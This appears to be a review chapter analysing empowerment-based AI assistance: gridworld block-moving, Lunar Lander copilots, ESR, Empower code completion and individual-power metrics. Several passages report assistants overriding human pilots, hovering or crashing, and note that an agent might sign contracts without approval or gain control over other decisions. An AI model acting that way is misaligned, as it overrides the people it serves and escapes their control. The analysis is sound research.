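In the first experiment, a simulated person on a grid headed straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for them to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks one square at a time and did not know where the goal was. In one scenario, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surrounded them in the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials for each method in each scenario, with goals in random places, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

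They compared AvE with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it as the person moves. The candidates were either every square on the grid (a large goal set) or just two squares (a small one). In some trials with the small set, neither candidate was the true goal.

| Method | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
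|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, small set including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, small set missing the goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, large set | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| AvE, counting end states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| AvE, variance of end states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

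Goal inference was faster whenever it worked, and it always worked with a short, correct list of goals. With a large or wrong list, it often failed when the person started in the centre. The assistant would guess the wrong goal and push a block onto the true one. The person would then stop beside the block and wait, which gave the assistant nothing more to learn from, so both stayed stuck. An assistant trying to raise the person's empowerment would move the block away.

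The step counts make goal inference look somewhat better than it was, because they leave out the failed trials. The figure of 2.27 steps for the large goal set covers only the half of the trials in which the person reached the goal. But this was also a fairly weak version of goal inference. A person who stops next to a block gives a strong hint about what is under it, and a method that could use that hint would presumably escape the deadlock.

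AvE's advantage also depended on the grid being simple. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later found that AvE did well with two blocks, but in more crowded versions it did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

In this experiment, it is fairly clear that the person's control increased, because the assistant changes the surroundings while the person does all the walking. A person with a block on every side can't go anywhere, so their empowerment one step ahead is 0 bits. Once the assistant moves one block away, they can stay or leave, which is 1 bit.

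Even here, the score may have partly reflected what the assistant can do, not just the person's control. It counts the final positions of both the person and the blocks. The person cannot move blocks, so block positions can add to the count only if the sampled futures include the assistant's moves.

### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

The second experiment used the computer game Lunar Lander. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which appear in a different place each time. The craft moves quickly, and most people find it very hard to control. Each player had an AI copilot that could replace their commands before the craft carried them out. This is a form of shared control, in which a human and an AI steer the same device at the same time.

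The copilot's design comes from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. There are six possible commands, because the main engine can be on or off while the side thrusters push left, push right or do nothing. The copilot estimates a value for each command, which is the total future reward it expects if the craft carries that command out. Let $Q'(a)$ be the value of command $a$ measured upwards from the worst command, and let $a^*$ be the best one. A command is acceptable if

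$$Q'(a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(a^*),$$

where $\alpha$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. If the pilot's command is acceptable, it goes through. Otherwise the copilot substitutes the acceptable command that most resembles it. With $\alpha = 1$ the pilot always gets their way, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the best command is acceptable. Reddy and colleagues used 0.6 for human players of Lunar Lander, so a command needed at least 40% of the best one's value.

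Du and colleagues trained one copilot on a reward for landing between the flags and another on the same reward plus an empowerment bonus. To calculate the bonus, they simulated ten random flights from each state and took the variance of the craft's final positions. They tried weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and settled on 0.001. Neither copilot could observe the flags, but both had a record of the pilot's last 20 commands, which could contain hints about the goal. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the copilot with the bonus therefore combines goal inference with empowerment. The experiment shows what the bonus adds to an assistant that is already learning to guess the pilot's goal.

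The first tests used simulated pilots with various faults. The bonus helped most with a pilot that chose the wrong command 30% of the time, raising successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference with a pilot that was slow to change commands (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it). With a pilot that did nothing, the copilot landed between the flags 9.7% of the time with the bonus and 5.9% without it.

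Twenty people then each practised for 25 rounds and played 50 with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Because people improve as they play, the researchers varied which copilot came first. Both copilots had trained beforehand with the slow simulated pilot and kept learning as each person played. People landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% of the time with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0001$).

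The participants also rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With seven comparisons, one may easily look significant by chance, so the standard Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Statement (paraphrased) | With bonus | Without bonus | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot had enough control of the craft | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
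| The copilot frequently replaced helpful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot helped too little | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot got better as play went on | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| Some of the task was easier because of the copilot | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The pilot did better with the copilot's help | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

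After the correction, the only statistically significant difference is that people found the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. The answers about control and overriding were also better for that copilot, but with 20 participants those differences could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, the average answer on overriding was 4.5, slightly towards agreement that the copilot often overrode useful commands.

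The study had no condition in which people flew alone, so it cannot show whether either copilot was better than none. Reddy and colleagues included one in their study of 12 players. With their copilot, which had no empowerment bonus, players had significantly more landings and fewer crashes than they did alone. The human was evidently contributing too, because the pair landed in the right place significantly more often than the copilot by itself, though they also crashed more often.

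### Whose control the bonus raised

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's and copilot's empowerment is "coupled" because they fly the same craft. The bonus measures how widely the craft's final positions vary when its engines receive random commands, which neither come from the pilot nor pass through the copilot. The bonus therefore depends on where the craft is and how it is moving, not on who is steering.

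If each of the six commands has a different result one step ahead from some position, the craft has $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, of empowerment there. This is also the joint empowerment of the pair, since the copilot can issue any of the six commands. The pilot's part of it depends on which commands the copilot lets through.

| What the copilot does | Human empowerment | Human share | Bonus at this position |
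|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on every command | 2.58 bits | 100% | Same |
| Lets the pilot control the main engine and works the side thrusters itself | 1 bit | 39% | Same |
| Ignores the pilot | 0 bits | 0% | Same |

The middle row exaggerates what participants described. They generally said that the copilot with the bonus made the craft more stable but left them with less control over the left and right thrusters. Most learned to work with this, letting the copilot slow the craft while they guided it towards the flags. The copilot without the bonus was hardly better at leaving the pilot in control. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues have posted recordings in which it sporadically takes over and crashes the craft.

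Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that states can remain accessible entirely through the actions of others. For example, an airline passenger can reach many cities without touching the controls.

When Du and colleagues set the weight on the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. The bonus is larger high above the ground because the craft can drift in any direction and random flights end far apart, while flights that start just above the ground soon end on it. The copilot also collects the bonus at every step of a round that can last 1,000 steps, but the landing reward only once.

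This preference then leads the copilot to override the pilot, because it replaces commands whose value is too low. Suppose the worst command has a value of 0, hovering is worth 6 and descending is worth 10. With a tolerance of 0.6, a command needs a value of at least 4, so the copilot lets the pilot descend. If a large bonus meant to represent the pilot's control raises the value of hovering to 30, the threshold rises to 12. Descending now falls below the threshold, so the copilot hovers even though the pilot needs to descend.

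At the weight used with the participants, the bonus clearly did some good, but the definition of empowerment makes it hard to say what kind. The pilot and the copilot have the same six commands, and the copilot can only replace one with another. So at any given position, it cannot give the pilot more empowerment than they would have flying alone, provided the pilot can react in both cases. It can preserve the pilot's empowerment by passing on every command, or it can reduce it. But it can also steer the craft towards positions from which the craft can reach more places.

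But channel capacity ignores human limits, as Heitzig and Potham object, and those limits are most of what makes this game hard. By that measure, a solo pilot can land anywhere that some sequence of commands would take the craft, even though a real pilot crashes. If a copilot keeps the craft upright, the pilot may lose control of the thrusters but gain control of where the craft lands, which they probably care about more.

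The landing results are some evidence that this happened. The copilot could not observe the flags, so it could land between them only by luck or by using what the pilot did. With a pilot who did nothing, it succeeded about 10% of the time. Real pilots with the same kind of copilot succeeded 33% of the time, although the two figures come from different set-ups and aren't strictly comparable. The bonus probably helped pilots land where they intended while reducing their share of moment-to-moment control over individual thrusters, though nobody measured that share.

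In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) address control more directly by counting how often the copilot replaces the pilot's command. They argue that earlier work, including AvE, did not consider how to let people make full use of their expertise. One version of their copilot can replace only a fixed number of commands per round, after which it must obey the pilot. Another is penalized for every replacement. In tests with simulated pilots on Lunar Lander and *Super Mario Bros.*, their methods intervened less and scored better than the earlier design by Reddy and colleagues.

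A count of interventions is easy to understand, but it gives every intervention the same weight. Correcting a command early might prevent a tumble and leave the pilot free to land anywhere, while replacing one just before touchdown might determine the outcome of the landing.

The count can also miss control that people hand over willingly. Reddy and colleagues had four people land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object. Only the pilot knew which object. The drone obeyed whenever the pilot pressed a key, and the copilot flew only when the pilot let go. People tended to turn the drone towards the object first and then let the copilot fly it to the pad. They could take back control at any moment, so their empowerment stayed high. But their effective empowerment over the flight path must have been much lower, because they had mostly stopped steering.

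For Lunar Lander, the missing measurement would be simple to make in a simulator. A researcher could pause a flight, give the copilot each of the pilot's six commands in turn, let it respond, and compare where the craft ends up. To measure what a real pilot controls over a whole landing, the researcher would also need to test only sequences of commands that a person could produce in time.

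## Assistants that learn to estimate the human's influence

In the Lunar Lander experiment, the empowerment bonus did not account for what the pilot actually did. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces a method that does, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). ESR learns, from records of a person and an assistant acting together, how much the person's actions reveal about what happens later. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to language models with a much simpler method called Empower.

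### From records to an estimate

ESR estimates effective empowerment, which reflects how the person and the AI actually behave and is measured a random number of steps ahead. After each step, the count continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average is ten steps, but the number is often only one or two and occasionally more than thirty, so the estimate covers both immediate and delayed effects. ESR is named after the "successor representation", an older idea in reinforcement learning and neuroscience that describes a state by the states that tend to follow it.

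Let $g$ be the later state, $s$ the present one, and $a_H$ and $a_R$ the actions of the human and the AI. ESR estimates how much likelier $g$ becomes once we know what the human did:

$$\log \frac{P(g \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(g \mid s, a_R)}.$$

Suppose a person in the hall with four working doors tries each equally often, and this time takes door 3 into room 3. The probability of ending up in that room was 1 given the door and one quarter without knowing the door, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. If doors 3 and 4 led to the same room, the ratio would be 2 and the choice would give 1 bit. The average over many such moments is the mutual information.

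A game with millions of possible screens has too many states to list these probabilities in a table, so ESR trains neural networks to turn each situation into a list of numbers, called a representation. $\phi(s,a_R,a_H)$ represents the present state and both actions, $\phi'(s,a_R)$ leaves out the human's action, and $\psi(g)$ represents the later state.

The networks learn through a matching exercise. The researchers take a batch of recorded moments, each with the later state that really followed it. The networks have to pick out the right later state for each moment from all those in the batch, and the right moment for each later state. The score for a pair is the inner product of its two representations, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If $x_i$ represents moment $i$ and $y_i$ its later state, training raises

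$$\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i}}\right].$$

Each fraction is the probability that the networks give to the correct match. This objective is a contrastive loss (with the sign reversed), because the networks learn by contrasting true pairs with false ones. The best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant:

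$$\phi\cdot\psi = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(g)} - \log C_1, \qquad \phi'\cdot\psi = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R)}{P(g)} - \log C_2.$$

Subtracting the second score from the first cancels $P(g)$ and leaves the quantity we wanted, plus a constant. The difference is the assistant's reward:

$$r = (\phi - \phi')\cdot\psi(g).$$

The constant doesn't change which policy is best, provided the assistant can't change how long an episode lasts. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a similar estimator with an exercise that runs only one way, from moments to later states. The paper points out that the leftover terms can then depend on the situation and the action, and so may not cancel. ESR's two-way exercise removes this dependence in principle, but only once training has fully succeeded.

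The assistant alternates between acting alongside the human, updating the representations with the new records, and using reinforcement learning to get more of the reward over time. It has to see the human's actions and learn by trial and error while the human is there, but it doesn't need a list of goals or a model of how the world works.

### What the estimate counts

Because ESR measures effective empowerment, the assistant gets no reward when a person always takes door 1, and none for opening a door that nobody would use. People who know exactly what they want can still generate a reward if their goals differ from one episode to the next. If someone heads for the kitchen on some days and the study on others, and the assistant can't tell which goal they have that day, their first step carries information about where they will end up.

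*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a mountain. A policy that maximises empowerment climbs to the peak, where every trail is available, and stays there, while policies with high effective empowerment go down the trails. An assistant that maximised a hiker's options would therefore have a reason to keep the hiker at the top, whereas ESR also rewards the descents. This partly answers Heitzig and Potham's objection about human limits, since ESR counts only influence that people actually exercise.

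The estimate can be higher than the true human empowerment, because both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ take the AI's current action as an input. The researchers found that including this action helped the assistant learn, especially in the harder tasks, and they suspect that it removes noise. Suppose the AI picks the position of the carousel at random each time. The person can't see the carousel, so they don't know which door to take and have 0 bits of empowerment. But the estimator is given the position, which determines where every door leads, so the estimate is 2 bits if the person tries the doors equally often. ESR therefore gives the assistant less reason to be predictable than the definition of human empowerment would. Unpredictability lowers the estimate only when it is in the AI's later actions, which the estimator isn't given.

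### A floor under the human's reward

People usually want particular things, and influence is useful mainly for getting them. The ESR researchers therefore prove a theorem that connects the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J.$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment, $e$ is about 2.718, and $J$ is the reward the person collects with this assistant, averaged over the goals they might have. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. The theorem assumes that people are noisily rational, which means they take each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{its value})$. They act at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always take the best action when $\beta$ is very large.

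The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable. It holds only for a sufficiently long horizon, with $\gamma$ close to 1.

Rearranging gives $J \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so the lower bound on the average reward rises with effective empowerment. The bound can be very low. $J$ is at most 1 on the paper's scale, and if effective empowerment is 1.44 bits (1 in the theorem's natural-logarithm units), the bound is 0.27 for a person with $\beta = 10$ and 0.027 for one with $\beta = 100$. For a given amount of influence, the bound is therefore lower for more competent people. The actual reward can also fall even as the bound rises.

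The proof relies on reachability for the claim that the long-run distribution of states doesn't depend on where the person started or what they did first. This assumption is reasonable for games that restart, but many real decisions are irreversible. A ten-year supply contract, for example, limits a café's options long after it signs.

This step also changes the theorem's meaning. If the direct effect of any single action fades over a long horizon, the action can predict the distant future only because it reveals something about the person's goal. Someone who walks towards the kitchen today probably likes being there and will keep going back. In the limit, then, the theorem relates reward to how much people's actions reveal about what they want, which isn't quite the same as how much those actions affect the future.

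The assumption of evenly spread goals is the hardest to defend, because people care a great deal about some differences between states and not at all about others. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ESR, examined this assumption for a single agent without an assistant. Their agent learns a set of skills (ways of behaving that lead to different places), then finds out what the reward is and picks the best skill for it. In worlds with a finite number of states, and with rewards that favour no state in advance, they prove that the average reward from the best skill is at least

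$$\frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice of skill and the later state. That is roughly half of $I$, again in natural-logarithm units.

They also prove that this guarantee fails under more realistic conditions. If some states are more likely than others to matter, then however much influence an agent has, it may gain almost nothing from it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a related objection to ESR itself. The guarantee also fails when states vary continuously and similar states have similar values. For example, a person who can put a chair in any of 1,000 spots within the same square centimetre has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but will hardly care which spot they choose.

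Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't establish which of two situations is better. Ji and colleagues give a geometric example, and a similar one can be built with doors. Suppose one hall has two doors, each of which always leads to its own room. Another has three doors, each of which leads to its own room 80% of the time and to each of the other two rooms 10% of the time. The first hall offers 1 bit of empowerment and the second 0.66 bits. Suppose also that the value of each room is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the person learns the values before choosing. They get 0.56 on average in the first hall and 0.59 in the second, so an assistant maximising empowerment would take them to the first hall, which is worse for them on average.

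### Blocks and kitchens

Because its guarantees are so weak, the case for ESR rests mostly on its experiments. The researchers reused the grid on which an assistant moves blocks for a simulated person walking to a goal, and increased the number of blocks from 2 to 5, 7 and 10. With two blocks, ESR eventually earned about as much reward as AvE but learned more slowly. With five or more, it earned significantly more than AvE. Goal inference and reward inference failed on all but the easiest version. ESR needed to look ahead, since a version that maximised only its immediate reward did far worse.

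The other test was *Overcooked*, a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare dishes together. The assistant controlled one cook, and a program that imitated recorded players controlled the other. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
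| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, but the random assistant is a more informative comparison than AvE. The random assistant outscored AvE in every kitchen, although the gap in Coordination Ring is within the margin of error. It also clearly outscored reward inference in Cramped Room. The AvE assistant must have been getting in the cook's way there, since the pair earned 5 points with it and 69 with an assistant that pressed buttons at random. ESR scored between 21% and 40% higher than the random assistant.

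The table doesn't include results for a cook working alone or for an assistant trained directly on the game's score, so we can't tell how much of the possible help ESR provided.

One episode in Coordination Ring shows how the objective encourages the assistant to build on the human's choices. A pot at the top of the kitchen was nearly full, but the human cook put an onion into a different, empty pot. The ESR assistant had waited for the human to act, and then added an onion to the same pot, although filling the nearly full one would presumably have finished a dish sooner.

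The humans in these experiments were all simulated. This matters more for ESR than for most methods because its reward depends on how people behave, and real people change their behaviour as they get used to an assistant or lose patience with it.

ESR's reward has no term for the AI's own influence, but it does discourage the AI from competing with the person over the same outcome. In the café where a coin decides whose vote on closing time takes effect, the owner's or the AI's, an AI that hears the owner's vote first would do best by always copying it. But the reward doesn't discourage the AI from taking control of everything else. An owner who chooses evenly among eight main dishes generates 3 bits whether the AI picks nothing or picks the starter, side dish and dessert. The owner's share could fall from 100% to 37.5% with no change in the reward. The researchers warn about a cruder problem,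 that anyone could reverse the sign of the reward and train an assistant to reduce somebody's influence.

### Stopping where the person has a choice

Programmers often use assistants that suggest code as they type. A long suggestion may start well but then solve a slightly different problem from the one the programmer had in mind, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. Empower trains a language model to write the part the programmer would obviously have written anyway, and then stop.

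The method needs only a collection of finished programs. For each program, the researchers pick a random point and treat everything before it as what the person has typed so far. They then ask a language model how likely the program's actual continuation is. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and Empower keeps the following number of them:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}.$$

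Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the model gives them. The rule selects the longest continuation whose total surprise, in bits, stays below a threshold $\eta$, which means the whole continuation must have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. That is about 80% for a threshold of 0.32 and 1 in 16 for a threshold of 4.

Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in ran`, and the program in the collection reads:

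```python
for i in range(n):
    total += prices[i]
```

With some invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Next piece | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ge(` | 99% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| `n` | 90% | 89% | 0.17 bits |
| `):` | 98% | 87% | 0.20 bits |
| `total` | 30% | 26% | 1.93 bits |
| `+=` | 90% | 24% | 2.08 bits |
| `prices[i]` | 25% | 6% | 4.08 bits |

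With a threshold of 0.32, the training example ends after `range(n):`, leaving the programmer to decide what the loop does. With a threshold of 4, it continues to `total +=` and stops just before `prices[i]`. The researchers then train the assistant to produce only the text up to the stopping point. The assistant learns where to stop from thousands of these examples, so it doesn't calculate a threshold when somebody uses it.

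The connection with empowerment comes from a short inequality. If $\ell_H$ is the next token the human writes and $\ell^+$ is the future text, then

$$I(\ell_H;\ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell_H \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell_H \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_H \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about what the person will type. If this uncertainty is close to zero, typing the text gives the person almost no influence over the future, so they lose little by letting the AI type it. The surprise of the text someone actually wrote is a rough, single-sample estimate of this uncertainty.

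The converse doesn't hold, because text can be hard to predict without involving a decision that anyone cares about, such as whether to call a variable `total` or `result`. The mathematics can't distinguish such choices from important ones. The paper measures influence only one moment ahead, when the token the person typed is still part of the program. Anyone who sees the program at that moment knows the token, so the subtracted term is zero and all of the uncertainty counts as influence. A choice between two equally likely variable names therefore counts as 1 bit of influence, the same as a choice between two equally likely algorithms.

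Empower is therefore further from the definition of empowerment than ESR. It never estimates what the person's actions lead to, and it uses no reinforcement learning. It assumes that people gain influence if they get to the unpredictable parts sooner.

### Simulated programmers

The researchers trained their assistants on 4,138 questions from the programming site Codeforces. The method is meant for text written by people, but here another language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the solutions. Gemma also simulated the programmer in the tests. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens of its own. In a second set of tests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the solutions and simulated the programmer.

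The table shows how often the finished program passed every test on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The alternatives were untrained assistants, with or without a limit on length, and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The margins of error are between one and two percentage points.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
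| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though its lead in the fifth is too small to be conclusive. An early version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reported an average improvement of 192% over one trained alternative, but that figure matches the result for a single pairing, Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B. The three pairings with Gemma average about 117% against the same alternative. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits the claim.

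Acceptance rates were less clear. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 54% to 60% of the suggestions from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens, compared with 32% to 49% of Empower's. Short suggestions are easy to accept even if they don't help much. The researchers therefore also used a score that gives no credit for a wrong program and gives a correct one less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write. For example, a correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 scores $0.999^{0.1\times 500 + 0.5\times 200}$, or about 0.86. Empower had the highest average score in every pairing.

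The results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so they can't show that any of these assistants helped. This is a serious gap because the simulated programmers were much larger models than their assistants. When a weak assistant helps a strong programmer, stopping early may be useful mainly because it keeps the assistant out of the way. If the assistant were the better programmer, stopping early could lower the success rate, and someone would have to decide whether the person's control was worth that reduction.

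### Eighteen real programmers

Eighteen people then tried the method. Each received one of two Python problems, simulating either a player who walks around a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked on it alone for up to 25 minutes, then with each of two assistants for up to 15 minutes. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

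| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.015$), but the difference in relevance could easily be ($p = 0.240$). These values correspond to 14 and 11 people out of 18 in one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double them, which still leaves the preference below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The evidence about deletions is stronger, since 17 of the 18 participants ranked Empower as the assistant whose work they had to delete less often.

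The difference in acceptance has a reported $p$-value of 0.0002. We get almost the same value by treating all roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But each person saw hundreds of them, and some people accept suggestions more readily than others, so the evidence is probably weaker than the $p$-value indicates.

Most of the benefit may have come from Empower showing less text. Participants saw about 9,000 characters of suggestions from Empower and 27,000 from the untrained assistant, estimated by multiplying the number of suggestions by their average length. They accepted fewer suggestions from Empower in total, about 17 compared with 21. An untrained assistant that made shorter or less frequent suggestions might have been just as popular. The simulations did include a ten-token limit, and Empower's programs still passed more often, so its choice of where to stop probably helps too.

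The threshold was also 0.32 in the simulations but 4 in the study with real people, after participants in a pilot tended to prefer that version. At 4, the assistant writes past some points where the person could have gone another way, as in the loop example. The study suggests that people liked an assistant that made fewer guesses than the untrained one. It is weaker evidence that they want an assistant to stop at every choice. The questionnaire had no question about whether they felt in control, and the paper doesn't report how many people solved their problem with each assistant.

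### Agents that finish whole tasks

An agent that turns a single instruction into a finished program may have few or no natural places to stop, unlike a coding assistant that suggests one line at a time. The Empower paper suggests extending the method to agents, which would take an action whenever the person would predictably have taken it. No published study appears to have trained an agent for whole tasks in this way.

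The threshold rule would be awkward to apply to long tasks because surprise adds up. Suppose the person would have taken each step of a task with 97% probability. With a threshold of 0.32, the agent would have to stop after 7 steps. With a threshold of 4, it could take 91 steps, but the chance that the person would have made all of those choices is only about 6%. Most of the differences might be trivial, but one might ruin the project. To pause only at the important differences, the agent would need to distinguish them from the trivial ones, which it can't do from predictability alone.

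Where the agent stops also depends on how well the model predicts the person. The researchers withheld the problem statement from the model that measured surprise, so it evaluated each continuation from the code alone. A model given the problem statement would predict much more of the program, as would a more capable model or one with information about the programmer's habits. The training examples would then be longer and the person would write less, even with the same rule and threshold, and with a perfect predictor the agent would never stop.

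Predictable decisions can be important. Suppose a café owner approves 95% of the supply contracts that an AI presents. An approval then carries only 0.07 bits of surprise, so under the stricter threshold of 0.32 the AI would sign without asking. Yet the owner had 1 bit of empowerment over each contract as long as they could refuse it. The rule is based on what people usually do, so it gives almost no weight to a power they rarely use, such as a veto. I think this is the strongest reason not to extend Empower to agents without a separate rule about which decisions need approval.

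Empower limits the AI in one respect, by training the assistant to decide only a little at a time. But this limit resets with every suggestion, and it is based on how surprising the AI's choices are, not how much they affect. The researchers argue that their work doesn't risk creating an AI that seeks power for itself, because they train it to help a person. ESR and Empower indeed don't reward the AI's own influence, but they don't penalise it either, and other parts of an agent's training may well increase it.

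Song and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They adapted ESR's estimator to language models that act over many turns, and used it to measure the AI's own effective empowerment. On text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. On web browsing and other tasks that require tools, agents with more effective empowerment generally performed better. If that holds widely, developers who train agents to be more capable will tend to give them more influence, whether or not they intend to.

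## Influence that serves the human's goals and influence that does not

A person can have many bits of empowerment and still be unable to get anything they want. A café owner who controls only the menu's typeface and paper, with 1,024 possible combinations, has 10 bits of empowerment, more than an owner who chooses among 500 main dishes. To distinguish useful influence from the rest, a measure has to refer to goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider every goal a person might have, so they don't have to guess which one the person has. Their 2026 paper derives a revised version from axioms, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have worked out how it relates to empowerment.

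### Counting goals instead of outcomes

The resulting measure is individual power. A goal here is a set of states that somebody might want to reach, such as all the states in which they are in room 3. For each possible goal $g$, we suppose that the person is pursuing it and let $C_g$ be their chance of reaching it, reduced slightly for each step it takes. Individual power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

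where $\zeta$ is an exponent greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2. The table applies the formula to the hall with four doors, with the four rooms as the possible goals and no reduction for delay.

| Situation | Chance of reaching the room they want | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every door leads to its own room | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A coin toss decides whether the carousel turns by one room | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
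| The carousel stops at a random position | 25% | −2 bits | 0 bits |
| Every door leads to its own room, but the person can't tell which and picks at random | 25% | −2 bits | 2 bits |

A 50% chance contributes a quarter to the sum, so four such goals add up to 1, whose logarithm is 0. The 2026 paper also counts the person's present state as a goal they have already reached, which adds 1 to the sum and keeps individual power from falling below zero. The table leaves that goal out, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do.

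The last row shows the biggest practical difference between the two measures. Empowerment is calculated as if the person makes the best possible use of the doors. Individual power is calculated from a model of how people actually behave when they want something, so a confusing building lowers it.

With an exponent of 1, the coin toss in the second row would leave the person with 1 bit, as much as if they could reach either of two rooms for certain. Heitzig and Potham think that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two gambles, which requires an exponent above 1. They chose 2 largely for symmetry. If one of $k$ outcomes happens at random whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the $\log_2 k$ for full control. This choice is a convention and isn't evidence about how much people value reliability.

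Whoever sets the exponent decides how much variety an assistant gives up for reliability when it chooses how many options to offer. An assistant maximising empowerment would make a menu as long as possible. Heitzig and Potham instead assume that a diner facing $k$ dishes picks the one they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how accurately they choose. With an exponent of 2, individual power is highest at about $e^\beta-1$ dishes. For $\beta=3$, 19 dishes give 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.6 bits for 4 dishes and 1.5 bits for 100. But with 19 dishes the diner gets the one they wanted only 53% of the time. An exponent of 3 would shorten the menu to about 10 dishes and raise that chance to about 70%.

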